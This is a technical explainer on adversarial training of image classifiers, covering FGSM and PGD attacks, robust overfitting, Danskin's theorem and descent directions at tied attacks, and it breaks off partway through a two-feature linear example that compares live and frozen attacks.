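# Analysing adversarial training when the attacks depend on the model being trained

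## How adversarial training makes its own training data

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, harder to fool. Before each update, the training procedure slightly alters the inputs to raise the model's current error, then fits the model to the altered inputs under their original labels. Because the alterations depend on the current model, each update also changes the data for the next one.

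Adversarial training is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a model misclassify them. Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, reprints the standard illustration, in which a neural network recognises a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence but, after a change that people can hardly see, classifies it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Tian defines the adversarial examples for a labelled image as the permitted alterations that a given classifier gets wrong, so the set changes when the classifier is replaced or trained further.

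*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the nearly linear behaviour of networks in high dimensions. A linear model scores an input $x$ by the dot product $w\cdot x$ with its weights $w$. If each of the $n$ coordinates of $x$ shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so a shift of 8/255 in each (on a scale from 0 to 1) raises the score by about $96m$.

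### The objective and the attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that generates these pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, which in practice is taken over a finite training set. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change to the input, $\|\delta\|$ is its size in a chosen norm, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Most experiments use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest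 change to any single coordinate. With this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in an image change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some experiments use the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary Euclidean length.

The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed model, and the outer minimisation trains the model. This formulation is attractive because a value near zero would mean that almost no perturbation within the budget could fool the model. For a deep network, though, the loss has many separate peaks as a function of $\delta$, so nobody can solve the inner problem exactly and training relies on approximate attacks.

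The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (how fast the loss rises as each coordinate increases) and moves every coordinate by the full budget in the uphill direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this one step finds the true maximum. For a network it is a guess, since the slope at $x$ may say little about the loss some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the slope each time:

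$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^k} L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ projects the point back into the allowed region. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The first point $x^0$ is usually chosen at random inside the region, and PGD-10 takes ten steps. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, although the attack increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.

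To check how much the attack might be missing, they also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, although the peaks it found were far apart. This is decent evidence that PGD does about as well as any method that relies on gradients, but they concede there may be isolated higher peaks that such methods rarely reach.

### One iteration

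At iteration $t$, with parameters $\theta_t$ and learning rate $\eta$ (the size of the parameter step), the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of $m$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$.
2. Attack each example through the current parameters $\theta_t$, for instance with PGD-10. Write $\tilde{x}_i = Q_{\theta_t}(x_i,y_i)$ for the result.
3. Treat each $\tilde{x}_i$ as a constant, like any stored image.
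4. Take one gradient step on the altered batch: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i L(\theta,\tilde{x}_i,y_i)$, with the gradient evaluated at $\theta=\theta_t$.
5. Discard the $\tilde{x}_i$ and return to step 1.

A perturbation made in step 2 is a live attack, meaning that its source model (the model used to compute it) is the same model that will train on it. Goodfellow and colleagues already used live attacks in 2014. Their loss gave equal weight to clean and FGSM-altered inputs, and they described continually updating their supply of adversarial examples against the current model. On MNIST's handwritten digits, their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

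The altered input in step 3 depends on $\theta_t$, so a full derivative of the loss would include a term for how the attack changes with the parameters. Standard implementations omit this term, as Tian notes, and treat the attack as constant. For FGSM the term would add nothing useful, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that gradient descent therefore cannot account for how the attack will change. They also tried smooth attacks, for which the gradient does include this change, but these regularised the model less well. Whether it is valid to treat the attack as constant depends on how well step 2 solves the inner maximisation, which the next section discusses.

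### The induced distribution

Steps 3 and 4, taken alone, are ordinary training. Only the data are unusual. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, gave those data a name: if $(X,Y)$ is a random draw from $\mathcal{D}$, the induced distribution $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$ is the distribution of $(Q_{\theta_t}(X,Y),\,Y)$, that is, of attacked inputs with their original labels. An iteration of adversarial training is then one step of standard gradient descent on a sample from $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$, and the run as a whole is a loop:

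$$\theta_t \;\longrightarrow\; Q_{\theta_t} \;\longrightarrow\; \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t \;\longrightarrow\; \theta_{t+1}$$

Robust error is the share of inputs that a model misclassifies under attacks computed through that model. In this notation, the robust error of $\theta_t$ on the original data equals its plain error on $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$, provided that both use the same attack. The identity holds only when the two indices match. The error of $\theta_{t+1}$ on $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$ is its error on somewhat outdated attacks, computed through $\theta_t$.

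How far can $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$ drift from the original data? In one sense, hardly at all. The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ between two distributions is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving probability from one to the other, where cost grows with the distance travelled:

$$W_p(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t)=\inf_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,d(z,\tilde z)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing draws $z$ from the first distribution with draws $\tilde z$ from the second, and $d$ adds the $\ell_\infty$ distance between inputs to a distance between labels. The attack gives one such pairing, since it sends $(x,y)$ to $(Q_{\theta_t}(x,y),\,y)$. It keeps the label and moves the input by at most $\varepsilon$, so $d\le\varepsilon$ for every pair. Since $W_p$ is the minimum over all pairings, $W_p(\mathcal{D},\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t)\le\varepsilon$ for every $p$ from 1 to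 infinity and at every training iteration $t$.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) both prove that a model's worst-case loss under attack equals its highest ordinary loss over all distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, as long as the distance rules out changes of label. These distributions form a fixed ball around the clean data. At each iteration, the attack picks roughly the worst distribution in the ball for the current parameters, so the choice changes as the parameters change.

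The ball is small, but datasets within it can pose very different learning problems. Suppose someone adds one faint fixed pattern to every cat picture and the reverse pattern to every dog picture. No image has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, yet a learner can now read the label off the pattern and never learn what a cat looks like. *Better Safe Than Sorry* deals with adversaries who corrupt training data in a similar way. Its remedy is adversarial training on the corrupted data. Because distance is symmetric, if the corrupted data lie within $\varepsilon$ of the originals, the originals also lie within $\varepsilon$ of the corrupted data, so this training minimises an upper bound on ordinary loss over the originals.

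The perturbations in adversarial training are not designed to mislead a learner in that way, and they need not have the same effect, but their closeness to the original data does not guarantee that they are harmless. Tian stresses that models trained on $\mathcal{D}$ and on $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$ may behave very differently. In *Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions*, Tian and Mao (2025) report from experiments with fresh models that the induced distribution becomes harder to learn as adversarial training continues.

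### Why such a run is hard to read

In ordinary training, random crops and flips change the images from one epoch (one pass through the training set) to the next, but the distribution they are drawn from does not depend on the model's parameters. In adversarial training, the distribution $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$ changes with the parameters $\theta_t$. An MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives some idea of the possible shift. Their conventionally trained network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made on itself, but only 40.9% of those made on its adversarially trained counterpart. This shows that attacks made on the two networks differ considerably, but because the networks were trained separately, it doesn't show how fast attacks change within a single run. When a late checkpoint behaves worse than an early one, the later updates may have damaged the model, the later data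 may have taught it something worse, or each may have contributed to the other.

The training loss inherits the trouble. Write $L(\theta_a;\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_b)$ for the average loss of the parameters from iteration $a$ on the attacks from iteration $b$. A training log contains only the matched values, and the change from one to the next splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta_{t+1};\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_{t+1})-L(\theta_t;\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t)=\big[L(\theta_{t+1};\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t)-L(\theta_t;\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t)\big]+\big[L(\theta_{t+1};\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_{t+1})-L(\theta_{t+1};\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t)\big]$$

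The first bracket is the model's progress on fixed attacks, and the second is the effect of recomputing the attacks on the new parameters. If the inner maximisation were exact, the second bracket could never be negative and the logged loss would track a single fixed objective, though it would still not show the two brackets separately. FGSM and PGD provide neither guarantee. The attack may weaken during training, so a falling loss could come from a stronger model or a weaker attack.

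Mądry and colleagues found that training loss against PGD fell steadily, with sharp drops whenever they cut the learning rate, and took this as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem. That interpretation assumes that PGD stays about equally effective throughout training. Their restart experiments, on both conventionally and adversarially trained networks, partly support this assumption. For single-step attacks, the assumption can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes an FGSM run in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch while the model continued to resist FGSM, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

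Changing one setting and comparing the runs, the usual remedy for confusion, also does not work as it normally would. Two runs with different learning rates have different parameters after one step, and therefore different training data. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), after a cut in the learning rate, the model correctly classified most of the adversarial examples that had fooled it before the cut. The authors concluded that the smaller steps let it memorise fine features faster than the attack could exploit them. That may be right, but the cut also led the live attack to produce new perturbations, and the later course of the run reflects both the smaller steps and the new perturbations.

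Architecture raises the same problem. Mądry and colleagues found that a very small network that learned well from clean digits predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack. They also found that, as networks grew, the gradients of source and target models became less alike and attacks transferred less well between them, so widening a network changes its training data as well as its capacity.

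### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting has done the most to draw attention to the attacks' dependence on the model. Late in adversarial training, robust error on test data rises while robust error on training data keeps falling. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) was the first paper to describe this as a general phenomenon. It was a surprise because in ordinary deep learning, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, and test error keeps falling or at worst levels off.

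Their main example repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, with cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust test error under PGD-10 dipped to 43.2%. From there it climbed, and it finished at 51.4%. Robust training error, meanwhile, went almost to zero. The same thing happened on other image datasets under $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise in points |
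|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row deserves some caution because Rice and colleagues obtained it by continuing to train models that others had released, and the final figure varied by almost nine points over the last five epochs. On the three smaller datasets, the rise was milder under $\ell_2$ attacks, between 1.2 and 5.7 points.

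Rice and colleagues then tested whether common changes to the model or its training would prevent the overfitting. With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust error changed more smoothly but still eventually rose, and its lowest value was worse. Wider networks had lower robust error overall, but the gap between the best and final checkpoints remained at every width. Weight penalties and data augmentation, on their own, did no better than early stopping, and 1,000 held-out images were enough to decide when to stop. Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. Plain PGD training, stopped at the right time, reached 43.2% robust error, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that many considered a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues distinguished this overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, which is specific to single-step training.

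The cause is still in dispute. Tian and Mao cite two published accounts that seem to contradict each other, since one blames fitting examples with high adversarial loss and the other blames fitting examples with low loss. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several recent explanations based on algorithmic stability and training dynamics. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), Wei, Guo and Wang report a CIFAR-10 run that peaked at epoch 108 of 200, but still list the mechanism as an open problem and call the training dynamics a black box. They add that the effect is stronger at larger budgets and much weaker at 2/255. A larger budget lets $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_t$ stray further, but it also makes the task harder, so we cannot determine from the live run alone whether the loop or the harder task strengthens the effect.

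Researchers have several ways to deal with this dependence. They can leave the run unchanged and score its attacks and models separately at saved checkpoints. They can train the model on a fixed set of altered inputs; similarly, Wang, Pan and Wang, in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study models trained on perturbed data as a substitute for per-step adversarial training that is easier to analyse. They can take attacks from a different source model, so that the model being trained no longer affects its own training data. They can hold one part of a live run fixed, such as the strength of the attack, while the rest continues to interact. Or they can solve a case simple enough for exact equations, as *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) does for training by stochastic gradient descent.

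## Checking when the attack may be treated as fixed in an update

To see what an update leaves out when it treats the attack as constant, take a single example and write $\delta(\theta)$ for the perturbation that the attack returns when the parameters are $\theta$. The loss is then $L(\theta,\,x+\delta(\theta),\,y)$. The parameters enter it twice, directly and through the attack, so its total derivative has two terms:

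$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,L(\theta,x+\delta(\theta),y)=\nabla_\theta L+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L$$

An update that treats the attack as fixed uses only $\nabla_\theta L$ and omits the term for the perturbation's dependence on the parameters. That term is the product of the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the parameters and the derivative of the loss with respect to the perturbation. Omitting it does not change the gradient when this product is zero.

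### Danskin's theorem

Suppose the attack solves the inner maximisation exactly. The robust loss on the example is then

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives its derivative. It requires a closed and bounded set of allowed perturbations, a loss that is differentiable in $\theta$ for each of them, and a gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ that varies continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. If exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum at $\theta$, then $\phi$ is differentiable there and

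$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

So the gradient with the attack held constant is the true gradient of the robust loss.

If $\delta^*$ lies strictly inside the budget, the product is zero because the slope $\nabla_\delta L$ is zero at an interior peak. Most attacks end up on the boundary, where the slope is usually not zero. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, though, each coordinate still contributes zero to the product, because a coordinate that the slope pushes against its limit stays there when $\theta$ changes slightly, and a coordinate short of its limit has zero slope.

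A short argument covers all cases without assuming that $\delta(\theta)$ has a derivative. Move the parameters a small distance $t$ in direction $h$, let $\delta_t$ be the worst perturbation at the new point, and write $L(\theta,\delta)$ for $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$. Each perturbation is the worst at its own parameters, so

$$L(\theta+th,\delta^*)-L(\theta,\delta^*)\;\le\;\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)\;\le\;L(\theta+th,\delta_t)-L(\theta,\delta_t)$$

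Both outer expressions hold the perturbation constant and change only the parameters. As $t$ shrinks, $\delta_t$ approaches $\delta^*$ because $\delta^*$ is the only maximiser, and both outer expressions divided by $t$ approach $h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)$. The middle expression divided by $t$ lies between them, so it has the same limit.

### A model with one weight

Take the loss $(y-w(x+\delta))^2$ with $x=y=1$, a single weight $w=2$ and a budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$. The model predicts $2(1+\delta)$ where the correct answer is 1, so the worst perturbation is $\delta=+0.1$, with a loss of $(1-2.2)^2=1.44$. With $\delta$ held constant, the gradient is

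$$-2(x+\delta)\big(y-w(x+\delta)\big)=-2(1.1)(-1.2)=2.64$$

Whenever $w>1$, the worst perturbation is $+0.1$, so the robust loss is exactly $\phi(w)=(1.1w-1)^2$. Its derivative at $w=2$ is $2(1.1)(1.2)=2.64$, the same number. The loss does depend on $\delta$, with a slope of 4.8, but the worst $\delta$ stays at $+0.1$ when $w$ changes a little, so the missing term is $4.8\times 0=0$.

Suppose one large step, or many small ones, moves the weight to $w=0.5$. The prediction is then too low, so the worst perturbation is $-0.1$. The frozen attack, still at $+0.1$, gives a loss of $(1-0.55)^2=0.2025$, while the live attack gives $(1-0.45)^2=0.3025$. Danskin's theorem concerns the slope at one point, so it does not guarantee that the perturbation can be reused after the parameters have moved. Training to the end with $\delta$ fixed at $+0.1$ would reach $w\approx0.909$, where the frozen loss is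 zero but the live loss is about 0.033. The best achievable robust loss is 0.01, at $w=1$.

At the best point, $w=1$, the perturbations $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ give the same loss, so the maximiser is no longer unique. The gradients of the loss with respect to $w$ under these perturbations are $0.22$ and $-0.18$, and a descent step using either one raises the robust loss.

### Tied attacks

When several perturbations tie, Danskin's theorem still gives the rate at which the robust loss changes in any direction $h$. One computes the rate for each tied perturbation and takes the largest:

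$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\;h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

The maximum runs over all the tied perturbations, so a step lowers the robust loss only if it lowers the loss under each of them.

Suppose two attacks on the same image, A and B, tie for worst, and the model has two parameters. The parameter gradient is $(3,1)$ under A and $(-1,1)$ under B. To keep the arithmetic exact, let both losses be linear in the parameters. A step of size $\eta$ then has these effects:

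| Step | Loss under A | Loss under B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient: $\eta(-3,-1)$ | $-10\eta$ | $+2\eta$ | $+2\eta$ |
| Against B's gradient: $\eta(1,-1)$ | $+2\eta$ | $-2\eta$ | $+2\eta$ |
| Against their average: $\eta(-1,-1)$ | $-4\eta$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Straight down: $\eta(0,-1)$ | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ |

The update increases the robust loss at every learning rate, whichever attack the inner maximisation returns. There is another direction that would reduce the loss under both attacks.

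Mądry and colleagues wrongly stated, in a corollary to Danskin's theorem, that a step against the gradient at any single maximiser lowers the robust loss, provided that gradient is non-zero. Their proof shows that the loss rises along the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for a differentiable function but not at a tie, because the directional derivative is one-sided. In the example, the robust loss rises in both directions, at rate 10 along $(3,1)$ and at rate 2 along $(-3,-1)$.

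Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published the correction in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), with a counterexample that holds at every learning rate. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives students a simpler counterexample in *Mathematics of Data* (2023), using $\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}x\delta=|x|$ with $x$ as the parameter. At $x=0$ every $\delta$ ties. Picking $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, but stepping against that gradient to $x=-1$ raises $|x|$ from 0 to 1. A defender of the corollary might dismiss this case because $x=0$ is already the minimum. The example with A and B is harder to dismiss because the robust loss there could still fall.

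Using several maximisers at once fixes this. For losses that are convex in the parameters, *Mathematics of Data* and *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) both give the set of subgradients (the substitutes for a gradient at a kink) as the convex hull of the gradients at all the maximisers, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For A and B this is the line segment from $(3,1)$ to $(-1,1)$. Its shortest vector is $(0,1)$, with weight 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B, and the opposite direction lowers both losses fastest. Latorre and colleagues' training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), computes many maximisers to find such a direction.

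### Whether ties matter in practice

Because updates have a finite size, a step can raise the robust loss even when two attacks are only nearly tied. This matters because exact ties almost never happen, as a randomly chosen $w$ would almost never equal 1. Suppose the loss under A exceeds the loss under B by 0.01, and we take a step of $\eta=0.1$ against A's gradient. The loss under A drops by 1, but the loss under B rises by 0.2, so the robust loss rises by 0.19. The same update would lower the robust loss only if $\eta$ were below 0.005.

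Near-ties are probably common. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found similar loss peaks about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, at angles close to 90°, so many quite different perturbations nearly tie for worst. These near-ties are a problem only when the perturbations' parameter gradients conflict, and the result doesn't show whether they do. A step against A's gradient raises the loss under B only when the two gradients have a negative dot product.

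Even where the attacks conflict, recomputing the attack undoes much of the harm. Suppose training starts from the exact tie and the first step is against A. B is then the worst attack and remains so for three steps, so the next three updates are against B. Relative to the start, the robust loss after the four steps is respectively $+2\eta$, $0$, $-2\eta$ and $-4\eta$. The steps add up to $\eta(0,-4)$, straight down, and use A and B in the ratio 1 to 3 that the shortest vector requires. If the attack had stayed frozen at A, the loss under B would have risen by $2\eta$ at every step. Individual live updates can thus fail to lower the robust loss even though the whole run lowers it. Real networks are not linear, so this example shows how that can happen but does not guarantee that it does.

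The experiments fit this fairly well. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals) trained more stably with DDi than with PGD, and gained robustness faster early in training. On networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher labels the old corollary "proven wrong!" in his slides, but also tells students that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

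A later result gives a reason for caution about DDi's gains. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan, Cevher and colleagues, 2024) adapted DDi to text classifiers. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the DDi model kept 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, against 17.8% for a conventionally trained model. But the DDi model was almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, so changing a word barely changed its output probabilities and the attack had little to guide its search. When the researchers rescaled the model's outputs to reasonable confidence levels, searched for attacks on the rescaled version, and tried them on the original DDi model, its accuracy fell to 18.4%.

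Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that normalises the gradient. Adding this step to PGD training produced the same pattern, 58.0% before the correction and 17.7% after it. So in these experiments the apparent gain came from normalisation, and the better descent direction contributed little or nothing. The CIFAR-10 results may have a different explanation, since they tested only text, where attacks change words instead of changing pixels slightly.

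### Kinks in the robust loss

Ties also make the robust loss less smooth than the original loss. In the one-weight model, $(y-wx)^2$ is a smooth function of $w$ for any fixed input, but the robust loss has a kink at $w=1$, where the worst perturbation flips sign and the gradient jumps from $-0.18$ to $0.22$. The jump is $4\varepsilon$ for a budget of $\varepsilon$, so it shrinks from $0.4$ here to $0.04$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

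*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) takes the shape of this loss as its subject, and a simple bound gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose the parameter gradient changes by at most $K_\theta$ per unit of change in the parameters and by at most $K_x$ per unit of change in the input. Compare two parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, at which the worst perturbation is unique. These perturbations can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, so

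$$\|\nabla\phi(\theta_1)-\nabla\phi(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;K_\theta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon K_x$$

Without an attack, only the $K_\theta$ term remains, so the gradients at nearby parameters must be nearly equal. The $2\varepsilon K_x$ term does not shrink as the parameters get closer, so under attack the gradient can change direction abruptly between neighbouring points, and the change can be larger when the budget is larger. Near $w=1$ the size of the gradient never falls much below 0.2, so with a constant learning rate the weight keeps jumping back and forth across the kink, though smaller steps make the jumps smaller.

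ReLU also adds kinks, which break the differentiability condition in Danskin's theorem even when the attack is unique. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will never land exactly on a kink because the kinks have measure zero, which roughly means that a random point has no chance of hitting one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general version of the theorem, which covers non-smooth losses as long as their rate of change is locally bounded. That version still requires at least one exact solution of the inner maximisation.

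### Attacks that miss the maximum

Solving the inner maximization exactly is infeasible for deep networks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to PGD training, and justifies the method by its empirical results. Mądry and colleagues gave a partial justification for using the theorem. If PGD stops at a local maximum, the theorem can be applied to an adversary confined to a smaller region around that point, where it is the overall maximum. This is valid if the maximum is unique within the region, but the region depends on where PGD stopped. The next update may involve a different region, and a step that lowers the loss in one region can raise it elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

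*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* points out that a poor attack can also stop training altogether, because the gradient at the wrong perturbation may be zero. In the one-weight model at $w=1/1.05\approx0.952$, an attack that returned $\delta=0.05$ would make the prediction exactly right, so the loss and its gradient would both be zero and $w$ would not change. The true worst perturbation is $-0.1$, which gives a loss of about 0.020 and a gradient of about $-0.26$, so the weight should rise towards 1.

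Few attacks are that bad, but an attack can come very close to the maximum loss and still give the wrong gradient. If the returned perturbation lies within a distance $r$ of the true maximiser, the gradient is off by at most $K_x r$. But $r$ can be large even when the loss is nearly maximal, because peaks of similar height can lie far apart, as in the PGD restarts. Comparing the attack's loss with that of a stronger attack therefore tests whether the attack has weakened during training, but cannot guarantee that an update has the right direction.

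Under FGSM, which is an inexact attack, the missing term is zero almost everywhere. The usual update is therefore the correct gradient of the loss under FGSM, though that loss may differ from the robust loss. But when a coordinate of the input gradient changes sign, the perturbation jumps to another corner of the budget. With an exact attack, the old and new perturbations give the same loss at the moment of the switch, so the loss has a kink but no jump. FGSM can switch between perturbations that give different losses, which makes the loss jump, and the gradients on either side of the switch don't account for that change.

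### When the data respond without maximising the loss

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attack maximises the same loss that the update minimises. Some forms of adversarial training deliberately use different losses for the two. *Mathematics of Data* explains why, using a picture of a dog and a model with four classes. Suppose one perturbation gives the dog class a probability of 0.49 and the cat class 0.51, and another gives dog 0.26 and each other class at most 0.25. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is higher for the second perturbation, even though only the first makes the model misclassify the picture.

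The best targeted attack (BETA) maximises the margin by which some wrong class outscores the correct one, while the model still trains on cross-entropy. With two classes, cross-entropy increases with this margin, so Danskin's theorem applies as before. With more classes, a perturbation that maximises the margin may not maximise cross-entropy, so the term omitted by treating the attack as fixed can be nonzero. Coordinates pinned at an $\ell_\infty$ limit still contribute nothing to that term, so it depends only on the others.

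Cevher reports that BETA training nearly removed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 46.7% to 39.9% with PGD-10 training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with ten-step BETA training. Changing the objective altered both the training data and the missing term, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the term itself contributed.

Outside adversarial training, data often respond to a model without tending to maximise its loss. Perdomo and colleagues named such problems performative prediction in 2020. For example, a lender's model may put weight $w$ on some feature of loan applications. Once applicants learn this, they raise the feature, and by more when $w$ is larger. Let the shift be $\delta=0.05w$, with the same loss as in the one-weight model. At $w=2$ the shift is 0.1, the loss is 1.44 and the gradient with the data held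 constant is 2.64, all as under attack. But now $\delta$ moves by 0.05 for each unit of $w$, and the loss still has a slope of 4.8 in $\delta$. Holding the data constant therefore omits a term of $4.8\times0.05=0.24$ from the true gradient, which is 2.88.

The difference can persist after training settles. A lender who keeps refitting the model to the latest applications may reach a weight that is optimal for the applications it attracts. The gradient with the data held constant is zero there, but the missing term may not be. If it isn't, a slightly different weight would do better on the applications it would attract. In adversarial training, by contrast, if the attack is exact and the maximiser is unique, a zero gradient on the attacked data means that the gradient of the robust loss is also zero.

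## Working a linear example with live and frozen attacks

Danskin's theorem describes a single update, but the attack changes many times over a training run. We can follow these changes exactly in a linear classifier with two input features, because the worst attack, the trained weights and the robust accuracy (100% minus the robust error) all have formulas.

### The worst attack and its frozen copy

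The classifier predicts the label $y$, either $-1$ or $+1$, from the sign of $w\cdot x$. Its margin on an example is $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation adds $\sum_i y w_i\delta_i$ to the margin. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attack can choose each $\delta_i$ separately between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the lowest value of each term is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$. So the worst attack and the margin it leaves are

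$$\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attack does not depend on $x$. It moves every example of a class by the same vector, and so pushes the two classes towards each other.

Now freeze the attack at a source model with weights $v$ and train new weights $w$ against it. The margin becomes $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\cdot w$. As long as every weight in $w$ has the same sign as in $v$, this equals the live margin, however much the sizes of the weights differ. Once a weight crosses zero, its term changes from a penalty of $\varepsilon|w_i|$ to a reward of $\varepsilon|w_i|$, because the old perturbation now moves that feature in the helpful direction. The frozen attack therefore overstates the margin by

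$$2\varepsilon\sum_{i\,:\,\text{sign flipped}}|w_i|$$

### Two features, one of them weak

Let $yx$ be Gaussian with mean $\mu=(1.0,\,0.1)$ and independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 0.5, and let $\varepsilon=0.3$. The attack can lower the strong feature's mean from 1.0 to 0.7 and the weak feature's mean from 0.1 to $-0.2$. The strong feature still tends to indicate the correct label after this shift, but the weak feature now tends to indicate the wrong one.

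For the loss, take $-y\,w\cdot x+\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$, where the second term stops the weights from growing without limit. Its average gradient is $w$ minus the mean of $yx$, so the best weights on any dataset are simply that mean. For Gaussian data with equal spread in every direction, these weights also give the highest accuracy that a linear classifier can reach. Under live attack the margin is Gaussian too, which gives the robust accuracy directly:

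$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{0.5\,\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

Standard training gives $w=(1,\,0.1)$. The average attacked margin is $1.01-0.33=0.68$, its standard deviation is about 0.502, and the robust accuracy is 91.2%.

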